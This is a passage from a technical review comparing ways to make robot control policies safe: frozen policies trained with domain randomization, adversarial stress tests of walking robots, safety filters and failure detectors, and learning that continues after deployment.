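3. **Sample.** The simulator draws values from these ranges, mostly with equal probability across each range. Yu and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated humanoids at once.
4. **Train.** All the simulated robots run the same policy, and the algorithm adjusts it to raise the average return. Training took about 20,000 rounds of 24 steps. At 50 actions a second, that comes to roughly 15 months of walking, which one graphics card computed.
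5. **Transfer.** The researchers copied the weights to the real robot and ran it without further training.

Ranges vary between projects. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general policy for humanoid motion, *SwingBot* (2026) describes a humanoid that swings from bars by its arms, and *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid trained in martial-arts moves. The friction coefficient in the table is the sideways force a surface can resist, divided by the force pressing on it. Static friction applies before a contact slips, and dynamic friction applies while it slides.

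| Project | Friction coefficient | Body mass | Delay before an action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.2 to 1.25 | 2 kg lighter to 12.5 kg heavier | 0 to 2 steps (up to 40 milliseconds) |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.3 to 1.6 (static) | 1 kg lighter to 2 kg heavier | 0 to 2 steps |
| *SwingBot* | 0.6 to 1.0 (static, robot's own surfaces) | 85% to 115% of normal | 0 to 5 steps |
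| Lei and colleagues, final stage | 0.2 to 0.8 (dynamic) | 60% to 110% of normal | Not listed |

### Adapting while the weights stay fixed

A policy trained to do well on average across many worlds will do worse than it could in some of them if it cannot tell them apart. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for walking fast on a dry floor but 0 on a wet one, because it falls. Walking slowly earns 6 on either. If 10% of the training floors are wet, walking fast averages 9, so the best single speed is fast and the robot falls on every wet floor. If half are wet, walking fast averages only 5, so the best single speed is slow and the robot walks slowly even on dry floors. Slow is the better speed whenever more than 40% of the floors are wet. The developer's choice of training distribution therefore determines whether the robot is reckless or overcautious. A policy that recognised each floor would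 average 8 in the half-wet case by walking fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones.

Short-term memory makes this recognition possible. Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced an influential version, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for a four-legged robot in 2021. It has two training stages. In the first, a small network $\mu$ compresses the simulator's hidden parameters $e$ (friction, payload, motor strength and others) into a short code $z$. The policy receives this code along with its normal observation $o_t$, so it can learn one way of walking for slippery ground and another for a heavy load. This is the teacher:

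$$z = \mu(e), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, z)$$

A real robot cannot read $e$. In the second stage, the researchers trained a student network $\phi$ to estimate the code from the last $k$ observations and actions, by minimising its squared error:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(o_{t-k}, a_{t-k}, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert \hat{z}_t - z \rVert^2$$

On the robot, the estimate $\hat{z}_t$ replaces $z$. If the feet slide back further than usual after each push, the estimate moves towards "slippery" and the policy changes the robot's gait. This requires no reward and no change to the policy's weights.

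More recent systems often combine the two stages. The network that Yu and colleagues trained has a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step. From this memory it estimates the height of the ground around the robot's feet and predicts the next joint readings. A separate part of the network estimates the robot's velocity from its recent motion. The simulator supplies the correct values during training, but on the real robot the network has only its own estimates of them.

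In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross rough terrain using a sequence of recent depth images, then trained a variant that received only the latest image. In simulation, both versions succeeded almost every time on eight of nine terrains. On the ninth, a field of small boxes, success fell from 99% to under 2% without the image history, probably because a forward-facing camera loses sight of a small box before the foot reaches it.

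With this kind of memory, the student can estimate only hidden quantities that varied in training, or others that produce similar sensor readings. It also needs evidence to make an estimate, and the first evidence that a floor is slippery may be the slip that starts a fall.

### Results outside the laboratory

The best recent results come from humanoids, which fall more easily than four-legged robots. Yu and colleagues tested their robot 20 times on each of six obstacles in the laboratory. It succeeded in 115 of 120 attempts, including every attempt to climb or descend 15-centimetre stairs. Three of the five failures came at a 90-centimetre gap, which was wider than any in training. It also failed once on a 45-centimetre platform, which was also beyond the training range.

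Outdoors, the same robot walked 1.3 kilometres through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a reset or a misstep. It also crossed perforated metal flooring, loose pallets and a slippery trolley, none of which were part of its training, though Yu and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran in these tests. They also applied the method to a larger humanoid from another manufacturer and again report high success rates.

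Other projects provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The robot in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) crossed six real staircases of different shapes. In *UniReLo* (2026), a single set of weights controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid on an indoor floor, gravel, grass and slopes of up to 15 degrees. Grass was the only surface missing from training. Zhu and colleagues' hiking robot walked for four minutes across several staircases without help, although a person steered it by remote control. It also used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stop and stand before switching between them.

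Some projects accept that the robot will fall and train it to get up. In *ReLoco* (2026), a humanoid walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without falling. The researchers then tried 47 times to make it fall. It stayed up five times and got up without help after all 34 falls in which its policy remained active. In the other eight attempts, the robot's hardware protection activated immediately. Counting those eight as failures lowers the recovery rate from 100% to 81%. Lei and colleagues' robot takes about 0.7 seconds on average to stand up again. They note that recovering this fast is not always desirable, because it strains the machine and increases the risk to people nearby.

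These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims against freezing. Behdin and colleagues write that policies trained purely in simulation often fail on physical robots, and that methods such as domain randomization rest on the mistaken assumption that a training phase can close the gap between simulation and reality. Training does appear to close much of that gap for walks of tens of minutes over varied ground. Their objection still stands for longer periods, because none of these trials lasted long enough for a joint to wear or a season to change. Zhu and colleagues also limit their claims to one type of robot and to static environments, so their results don't support conclusions about streets full of people.

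### What the chosen ranges leave out

Developers appear to borrow many of the ranges they choose. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) and *Pro-HOI* (2026) all use static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and dynamic friction from 0.3 to 1.2. Lei and colleagues use the same dynamic range in their "moderate" setting. Three of these projects also push the simulated robot with the same maximum sideways and turning speeds. Shared code is a more likely explanation than four separate surveys of real floors. If so, any condition missing from the shared code is missing from the training of all these robots.

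A range of training conditions can be more demanding without being wider. In their "aggressive" setting, Lei and colleagues lowered dynamic friction to between 0.2 and 0.8, which added slippery floors but removed the grippiest ones, from 0.8 to 1.2. They also increased gravity but never reduced it.

None of the ranges in the table reaches the friction of wet ice, which can be below 0.1. The stress tests in *SafeMind* (2026), a controller with a safety filter for four-legged robots, include a sudden drop to that level. They also include heavy pushes, brief camera loss and abrupt steps, but the loss of friction was the hardest disturbance.

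Widening a range cannot help with an effect that the simulator does not model at all. Zhu and colleagues found an example at the edges of steps. A walking policy saves energy by taking short steps and placing its feet on the nearest edge. This is harmless in simulators, which simplify the physics of such contacts, but a real foot can slip. A policy trained without a penalty for edge contact succeeded on 99.8% of simulated stair descents but only 6 of 10 real ones. At gaps, it succeeded in 99.9% of simulated attempts and 3 of 10 real ones. The simulated tests ran 1,000 robots for 10,000 steps each, so a lack of simulated testing does not explain the difference.

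The problem was visible in simulation, but in the robot's foot placement rather than its success rate. At gaps, on average only 21% of the foot rested on solid ground under the policy trained without the penalty, compared with 84% under the policy trained with it. The policy trained with the penalty crossed 8 of 10 real gaps. Developers can sometimes catch failures that the success rate misses by also measuring how narrowly a robot succeeds.

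One remedy is to randomize the effects of physics that the simulator lacks, such as soft ground or odd motor behaviour, as well as the causes it models. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a method that does this by disturbing the turning force at each joint during training, in a way that depends on the robot's state. It reports better robustness with no loss in normal conditions. Extra disturbance does not always help, however, since an older method of adding random forces did worse in one comparison than ordinary domain randomization.

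A more accurate simulator doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined 18 modified copies of a neural-network simulator for a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, but prediction error was a worse guide to how well newly trained policies would walk than two other checks. One of those checks was to run an existing policy inside each copy and record how well it walked.

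Greater caution has mixed results too. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compared a standard policy with five that maximise the average return over only their worst outcomes, from the worst 5% to the worst 75%. The most cautious policy scored nearly twice as well as the standard one when commands arrived late or velocity readings drifted, but neither was best in all eight changed environments.

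### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, $n$ runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean runs therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but a thousand runs are too few to establish that. For continuous operation, if failures are equally likely at any moment, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 divided by the length of the failure-free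 period.

The published records look different in this light. The table uses the exact formula where $n$ is small.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 stair climbs (Yu and colleagues) | 14% of climbs |
| 40 minutes outdoors (Yu and colleagues) | One failure every 13 minutes |
| 34 recoveries from falls (*ReLoco*) | 8% of falls |
| 6 different staircases (*Generate, Track, Improve*) | 39% of staircases |
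| 200 pushes of 50 newtons (*SafeMind*) | 1.5% of pushes |

Even these figures are valid only if the researchers fixed the number of trials in advance and reported all of them. The figures for staircases also require that the researchers chose the staircases at random.

A robot that climbs stairs ten times a day makes 3,650 climbs a year. At a failure rate of 0.3%, it would fall about 11 times. Showing that it falls less than once a year takes about 11,000 climbs without a fall. One robot would need about three years to make that many, but a fleet of 100 with identical weights could do it in 11 days. Freezing helps most here, although with a fleet that size, the climbs would probably take place on customers' stairs.

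The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand climbs of one staircase provide little evidence about other staircases. A small change in conditions can also make a reliable robot fail often, and many successful trials under the original conditions would not predict this. In *Mind Your Steps* (2026), a humanoid climbed stairs with steps 32.5 centimetres deep. It succeeded 100% of the time when the steps were 10 centimetres high, 74% at 12 centimetres, 30% at 12.5 and 6% at 13.

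### Searching for the fall that random tests miss

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, showed how misleading test results without failures can be. They trained a simple walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and applied four standard push tests in simulation, with forces of up to 100 newtons in each direction. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. By the $3/n$ rule, its failure rate under such pushes was below about 0.3%.

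They then trained a second policy, an adversary, to choose the pushes. It observed the robot's movements and earned reward for making it fall, within the same force limit. It made the robot fall every time. The two results are compatible because the rule covers pushes drawn at random, and the adversary timed its pushes to the robot's stride.

People found these weaknesses hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the simulated robot fall by using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Three succeeded. An adversary under similar limits made the robot fall in 1.4 seconds on average.

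The researchers also attacked a much stronger policy, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. This time the adversary could alter the walking command by up to half a metre per second and the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, but it had to change both gradually. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, first in simulation and then in reality, where the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the floor. It stayed upright when the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, because the robot's estimate was wrong by almost that much on an ordinary indoor floor.

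In simulation, the adversary could also apply small forces to the feet. No single type of disturbance could make the robot fall under this policy, but any two together could. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of protective falling, supports this with experience from hardware, listing six main causes of falls and noting that they rarely occur alone. For instance, a foot may slip during a control delay. Testing six causes at ten levels each takes 60 tests if each cause is tested alone, but a million to cover every combination, even without varying their timing.

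A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, a form of domain randomization, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same force limit still made it fall.

A defender of freezing can fairly reply that natural disturbances, unlike the attacks, are not timed to make a robot fall. The attacks prove that ordinary-sized errors can combine to cause a fall, but they do not show how often this would happen by chance. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible without estimating a rate.

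Training against the attacks can also improve the policy before it is frozen. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the adversary present in 5% of cases, because too many attacks make a robot overcautious. The retrained policy withstood new attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the real robot, and followed commands about as accurately as before. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to humanoids.

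A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because each search tends to settle on a single strategy. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the robot's walking score never made it fall. When Shi and colleagues retrained the simple policy against pushes from one side, a new adversary made it fall with pushes from the other. Each round of retraining also produces a new policy, so earlier clean trials don't count toward it.

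## The case for a frozen policy guarded by a separate safety system

If an adversary can reliably find a push that topples a robot, no amount of testing will show that its policy is safe everywhere. Supporters of a second approach argue that nobody has to trust the policy everywhere, as long as a simpler component can overrule it. This component, called a safety filter or shield, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. The filter may only need to stop the robot before it hits something, which is a smaller problem than fetching a bowl and one that engineers can often analyse mathematically.

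### One control cycle

Suppose a four-legged robot is trotting down a corridor, and its policy chooses a new speed and direction ten times a second. The policy outputs a command to continue at full speed. Before the legs receive the command, the safety filter uses a model of the robot's motion to predict where the robot would be after following it for a tenth of a second. From that predicted state, the filter simulates a backup controller that only brakes. If the simulated robot stops without touching anything, the filter passes the command to the legs. If the simulated robot hits something, the filter discards the command and the real robot brakes immediately. The policy regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the check.

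The filter has to look beyond the present moment because a robot can be touching nothing and still be moving too fast to stop. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, defines the states that the filter should allow. Let $S$ be the set of safe states, and let $I$ be the states in which the backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still. Starting from a state $x = x_0$, let $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ be the states that follow if the backup controller takes over. The recoverable states are those from which it reaches $I$ within $N$ steps without leaving $S$:

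$$R = \{\, x : x_t \in I \text{ for some } t < N, \text{ and } x_0, \ldots, x_t \in S \,\}$$

A robot that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$. If the policy's action leads to another recoverable state, the filter allows it. If not, the backup controller takes one step of a successful recovery. The rest of the recovery is still possible from the resulting state, so that state is also in $R$. The proof holds for any policy, however bad, but it assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly.

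Many filters adjust an unsafe action slightly instead of replacing it. They use a barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ under action $u$, the filter accepts $u$ only when

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha\, h(x) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first term is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ is changing, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink no faster than $\alpha h$, so the robot has to slow its approach as the margin nears zero. If the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. For a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from a wall, $h$ is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1.5 metres away and 0.5 metres per second from 0.75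 metres away.

To keep to that speed limit as it drops from 2 metres per second, a robot must decelerate at 4 metres per second squared. On wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it can decelerate at only about 1 metre per second squared, so it could satisfy the condition until it can no longer brake hard enough to do so. Recent filters therefore combine the barrier condition with a check that the robot can still recover.

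Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a robot may also oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck there and never finish its task, if its filter intervenes only at the last moment. A policy without memory is especially prone to this. Their filter simulates itself and the policy together several steps ahead to choose among the safe actions. In small grid worlds, a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path.

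### Results with and without a filter

Bastani tested shielding on the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a hinged pole. The cart had to roll to the right while keeping the pole within about 9 degrees of vertical. The policy trained on 200-step runs and was completely safe at that length even without the shield. On 1,000-step runs, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one was safe throughout.

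The shield made the cart travel less far. A simpler backup controller, which could hold the pole near its balance point but not bring it back from further away, was equally safe but barely let the cart move. A better backup controller therefore gives the policy more freedom. However, the test was easy for the shield, because only the length of the run changed and the shield had an exact model of the physics.

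Cinun and Hu (2026) ran a harder test in *SAFTER*. They trained a policy to steer a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, between obstacles, while a separate frozen policy moves the legs. The backup manoeuvre is to stop, and the filter checks the predicted stopping path against 120 laser range readings at 20 moments over the next four seconds. It combines these checks into one number, so it can calculate the smallest sufficient correction with a formula. This took 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with about 31 milliseconds for enforcing each check separately.

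The filter was active during and after training. On the training maps, the finished policy reached its goal in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on three unseen maps, with the filter on. The table compares its success rates with those of three alternatives.

| Training and filter | Small change of map | Medium change | Large change |
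|---|---|---|---|
| No filter in training or use | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Filter that checks only the present moment | 69% | 48% | 34% |
| Filter that checks recoverability | 99% | 89% | 61% |
| Same recoverability filter, cruder training | 90% | 42% | 6% |

On a real robot, the policy with the recoverability filter succeeded in 73% of 30 runs on one map and 77% of 30 runs on another. The policy trained and run without a filter succeeded in 10% and 0%.

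The last row of the table is evidence against the claim that a policy can be arbitrarily bad as long as it is guarded. Cinun and Hu used the same filter in both of the last two rows and changed only the training. In the cruder version, the algorithm updated the policy as though the filter's projection had not altered its actions. With the filter running, 94% of that policy's runs on the most altered map ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. Even the better-trained policy failed in 39% of runs on that map. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the policy to work with the filter.

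Training had also penalised the policy each time the filter corrected it. Without that penalty, failures on the most altered map fell from 39% to 21%. The pressure to avoid corrections seems to have made the policy worse in unfamiliar places, so a policy that rarely needs correcting may not be the safest.

### A safe region defined by what the policy can recognise

These filters need a model of the robot's motion and a definition of danger, and both are harder to provide when the robot handles objects. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) notes that spilling a liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. The paper studies policies that control a robot arm from camera images. These policies learned from human demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning, but they are also frozen in use and face the same distribution shift.

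The researchers defined the safe region as the arm positions from which the target object is in view and resembles its appearance in the demonstrations, as measured by the policy's own vision network. To find this region, they reconstructed the scene in 3D from the demonstration images, rendered the camera's view from many nearby positions, and compared those views with the originals. When the arm is about to leave the region, a recovery controller changes its motion just enough to keep it inside. The table gives success rates for a real arm sorting sweets into a bin with two types of policy.

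| Conditions | First policy, without and with recovery | Second policy, without and with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 60%, 87% | 70%, 85% |
| New starting positions and disturbances | 50%, 82% | 50%, 80% |
| New distracting objects | 52%, 84% | 48%, 84% |
| All of these changes | 42%, 84% | 45%, 83% |

The gains are large, and with recovery the success rate hardly depends on the conditions. Ahmed and colleagues call their method an "execution guarantee", but the arm still failed in roughly one run in six. Their mathematics assumes that a policy kept inside the region will reach its goal, though a robot can see an object clearly and still grip it badly. They acknowledge that the method does not model grasping. "Safe" here also means likely to complete the task, so a robot that mistakenly clears away a full cup of tea could stay inside such a region the whole time.

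### Failure detectors

When nobody can explicitly define danger, a failure detector can estimate during operation whether the policy is failing or about to fail. If so, the detector triggers a fallback behaviour, such as stopping, backing away or calling a person.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector called Sentinel, also for policies learned from demonstrations. These policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time, Sentinel samples many possible plans, measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlapping part, and adds the difference to a running score. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right will build up a high score.

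A robot can also fail while moving smoothly, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore has a second component, a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing. The model Agia used took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for detecting a stalled task but far too slow for a fall.

The alarm sounds when the running score exceeds a threshold, which Agia calibrates on past successful runs. For example, a developer might record the final scores of 50 such runs and set the threshold at the second-highest. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 51 ranks, ignoring ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 51, or about 4%. The method is appealing because this calculation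 requires no assumptions about the robot or the policy.

The bound is weaker with few calibration runs. Agia calibrated the real-robot version on ten successful runs, so even with the threshold at the highest of the ten scores, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 1 in 11, or 9%. The bound also does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never sounds would satisfy it. Agia notes that a guarantee of catching failures would require calibrating on failed runs too.

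In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, the policy succeeded ten times and failed ten times. The score caught eight of the failures on its own and all ten when combined with the video model. Each version raised one false alarm. The combined detector took nearly ten seconds on average to raise an alarm. As Agia says, the method detects failures as they occur and does not predict them, so the chair may already have hit something by the time the detector responds.

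### Why most alarms can be false

The test used equal numbers of successes and failures, but a policy good enough to sell should fail rarely. Suppose 1% of episodes fail, and a detector catches 95% of failures while sounding a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes:

- 100 fail, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 9,900 succeed, and the detector sounds an alarm in 495 of them.

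Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16%) are real. A household robot that attempts 100 tasks a day would sound about six alarms a day, about one of them real, and would miss a failure roughly every 20 days. People who have to check on the robot six times a day, usually because of a false alarm, may well start ignoring the alarms.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the policy fails. In the chair test, ten of the combined detector's eleven alarms (91%) were real. If the same detector, with the same error rates, monitored a policy that failed only 1% of the time, about 9% of its alarms would be real. At that failure rate, a detector that catches 95% of failures would need a false-alarm rate just below 1% for half its alarms to be real. Calibrating a detector to a 1% false-alarm rate by ranking scores takes at least 99 successful runs.

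A false alarm does little harm if the fallback is mild. If a robot has 500 false alarms in 10,000 episodes, slowing down for two seconds each time would hardly bother anyone, but calling a technician each time would make the robot useless. Developers can use a sensitive detector to trigger a mild response and require stronger evidence for a disruptive one.

### When the guard is wrong as well

A filter or detector can fail under the same distribution shift as the policy. The calibration argument holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Agia tested detectors outside that condition in a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs when the box had unfamiliar dimensions. One detector compared the policy's internal representation of each scene with those from the calibration runs. It raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs with familiar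 boxes and in 100% with unfamiliar ones. For a second detector, the best version of the plan-consistency score, the rate rose only from 6% to 7%. Both detectors used the same calibration method, and the calibration data would not have revealed this difference.

Filters based on a model of motion have an equivalent weakness. Cinun and Hu's model predicts that a robot travelling at 2 metres per second will stop within 0.25 metres during the backup manoeuvre. That is about the shortest possible stopping distance on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.1, the shortest is about 2 metres. The filter leaves roughly 0.8 metres between the front of the stopped robot and an obstacle, so on ice it would approve speeds that lead to a collision. A slippery floor can therefore make the walking policy and its safety filter fail at the same time.

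Cinun and Hu acknowledge the limits of their work. Their proof covers a simplified, continuous-time model of the robot, while the real filter updates ten times a second and checks the stopping path only at selected moments. The proof does not cover hidden or moving obstacles, arbitrary sensor noise, or legs that fail to follow the command. The unseen maps in their tests had new obstacle layouts but the same floor.

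Supporters of filters can reply that these errors are easier to manage than errors in a policy, because a stopping model depends on a few measurable quantities. The robot could brake once on a clear stretch of floor, compare the actual distance with the prediction, and widen its margins if the floor is slippery. The filter's model can also adapt while the policy stays frozen, as the shield in the diabetes study did. Designers could instead set the filter for the worst plausible friction at all times. Jin and colleagues describe filters that allow an action only if every outcome possible under their model is safe. But fewer actions pass as the range of possible outcomes widens, so a filter set for ice would make the robot very slow on carpet.

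### When stopping is dangerous

Every filter of this kind needs a safe state to put the robot in. A wheeled robot can usually stop, and an arm can often hold its position. A standing humanoid needs power to stay up, so an emergency stop that protects people from an industrial arm by cutting its power could make a humanoid fall on someone.

Bastani deals with this by treating balance as part of the backup. For a walking robot, a recovery policy would bring the machine to a standstill, and a simple feedback controller would then keep it upright. Reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy, since the filter simulates the recovery before relying on it. But the simulation is only as accurate as the model. The backup controller also uses the same legs, battery and sensors as the policy, so a weakened knee can disable both.

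Developers can train a controller for falls the robot can no longer prevent, as the humanoid study *SafeFall* did. This can protect the robot's fragile parts, but not necessarily a person standing next to it. Separate safety systems can also interfere with one another, as when the hardware protection on the *ReLoco* humanoid kept the policy from getting the robot up again.

A further precaution is to limit the robot's force and speed when it first arrives in a new place, then raise the limits gradually if nothing goes wrong. Limiting motor torque reduces how hard the robot can push against a person or a door it has misjudged. Limiting speed helps even more with collisions, because stopping distance and impact energy both grow with the square of speed. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a robot moving at half a metre per second can stop in about 13 centimetres, compared with 2 metres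 at 2 metres per second. The shorter distance is well within the margin left by the quadruped's filter.

These limits work best for arms and wheels, because a humanoid needs high torque in its legs to stay upright. Deciding when to raise the limits is also hard. Thirty hours without an incident give 95% confidence that incidents happen less than once every ten hours, but only at the speed and force the robot used during those thirty hours. After each increase, the robot operates under conditions nobody has tested in that building.

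## The case for learning after deployment

A safety filter can stop a robot before it hits a wall, but the policy underneath stays as it was at release, so the robot cannot learn to walk on a worn knee or pick up an unfamiliar kind of mug. Supporters of a third approach would let the robot keep learning while it works. Behdin and colleagues make the general case for this in their 2026 position paper, and several other teams have tried versions of it on real robots, one as early as 2020.

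### Why the best learner would never stop

The argument begins with the Big World Hypothesis, the claim that the real world is more complex than any learning system inside it can represent. A household robot's network has a fixed number of weights, and probably no setting of them produces the best action in every situation in every home. Even if a perfect setting exists, the developer may not have the time, data or computing power to find it.

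The world also keeps changing, for which Behdin and colleagues give four reasons. In a home, they might look like this:

- The robot's own actions change what it faces next. A robot that always puts clean bowls on the same shelf eventually meets a stack too tall to add to.
- Conditions change without the robot's involvement. Winter brings wet boots into the hall, and joints wear.
- People change their minds about what they want. Parents who used to want every toy off the floor may now want the half-built train track left alone.
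- Something happens that training never included, and it may be rare and very costly.

The remaining premise is that the system still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment. Behdin and colleagues call this "measurable deployment" and limit their conclusion to cases where it holds. They accept that a system with no reward has nothing to learn from, and that learning from a reward it receives only some of the time is an open problem.

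If all this holds, no policy available to the robot is best for everything it will meet, and the reward shows where the current policy falls short. The robot can then always gain by adjusting its policy further. Behdin and colleagues express this with a definition from Abel and colleagues (2023), under which a problem is continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning".

To make that exact, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the robot could run, and let a history $h$ be everything it has observed and done so far. A learning rule $\sigma$ turns each history into a choice of policy, which may be partly random:

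$$\sigma(h) \in \Delta(\Pi)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of probability distributions over $\Pi$. A learner has stopped if it keeps the same policy from some moment on, whatever happens. The problem is continual if the learner with the highest score never stops.

Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on $\Pi$. The earlier robot earns more by walking fast on dry floors but falls on wet ones. Suppose the floor is dry for half the year and wet for the other half, and the robot has only two policies, fast and slow. If it settles on one, it averages 6 at best. If it switches with the seasons, it averages nearly 8, losing a little while it notices each change. The best learner keeps switching, so the problem is continual. If the robot also has a policy with a short memory that slows down when its feet slip, that policy earns nearly 8 with its weights frozen. The best learner can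 then adopt that policy and stop learning, so the problem is no longer continual.

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of policies can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. This gives defenders of freezing a good reply, that a frozen policy can adapt through its memory. But the walking policy with the locked knee could draw on at most about 18 seconds of memory, which is long enough to register a wet floor but not a household's habits. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a limited memory can replace learning over a long deployment.

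I think the larger gap is elsewhere.

The argument concerns the best possible learner, so only experiments can show whether a particular algorithm on a particular robot will do better than a frozen policy on the same robot.

### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues offer a small experiment of their own. A simulated motor must swing up a hinged rod and balance it while the hinge rusts. At each step, the rod's speed of rotation $\omega$ changes as follows:

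$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \big(G_t + M_t - b_t\,\omega_t\big)\,\Delta t$$

Here $G_t$ is the effect of gravity, which depends on how far the rod leans, and $M_t$ is the effect of the motor, which is proportional to its torque $A_t$. The last term in the bracket is the drag from the rust, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The rust coefficient $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of time, plus a little noise. The reward is $-(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,A^2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, so it is highest when the rod is upright and still and the motor applies little torque.

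The learner chose among seven levels of torque and kept updating its policy through a single run of 250,000 steps with no resets. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The frozen copies eventually matched the learner on a pendulum without rust, but they fell behind on a rusting one because they had been trained on a smoother hinge and hadn't learned to apply enough torque. The learner's performance stayed close to its best. The same trend appeared across 30 runs, though the researchers show it only as curves and don't quantify the gap.

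The frozen copies were a weak baseline. Each had learned only from the rust levels up to the moment of copying, whereas a developer using domain randomization would have trained across the whole plausible range. Rust also affects how quickly the rod slows down, so a policy that remembered the last few steps could have estimated the rust level. And unlike a household robot, the learner received an exact reward at every step and could make mistakes without breaking anything.

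### Lyft and Cursor Tab

The paper's two successful deployments, Lyft's ride-matching system and Cursor Tab, are both software services. By Lyft's own figures, which Behdin and colleagues cite, the ride-matching system adds millions of rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year. Before the worldwide release, Lyft tested the system in switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live service and compare the results.

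Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain the model on users' reactions to its suggestions and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

A robot fleet cannot collect feedback on this scale. Cursor Tab handles about 25 million requests in 1.5 hours, while the largest robot experiment described below produced 9,834 attempts in a working day. A programmer also accepts or ignores a suggestion within moments, as a normal part of the work, but a robot making tea takes thousands of actions before anyone can judge the result.

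The cycle of collecting experience, retraining the policy and releasing it carries over to robots, as does Lyft's practice of comparing policies in service. But the paper's only robotics case study is about the gap between simulation and reality and does not describe a robot that kept learning after deployment, so the evidence on robots comes from other teams.

### A grasping arm in changed conditions

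*Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of whether more learning can restore a policy's performance after conditions change. The robot arm had learned to grasp objects from about 608,000 real attempts and picked up six difficult test objects 86% of the time. The researchers then changed the robot or its surroundings in five ways, each severe enough to make the frozen policy perform worse. Milder changes, such as a plain surface of a different colour or ordinary household lamps, did not affect its performance, which is evidence in favour of broad training.

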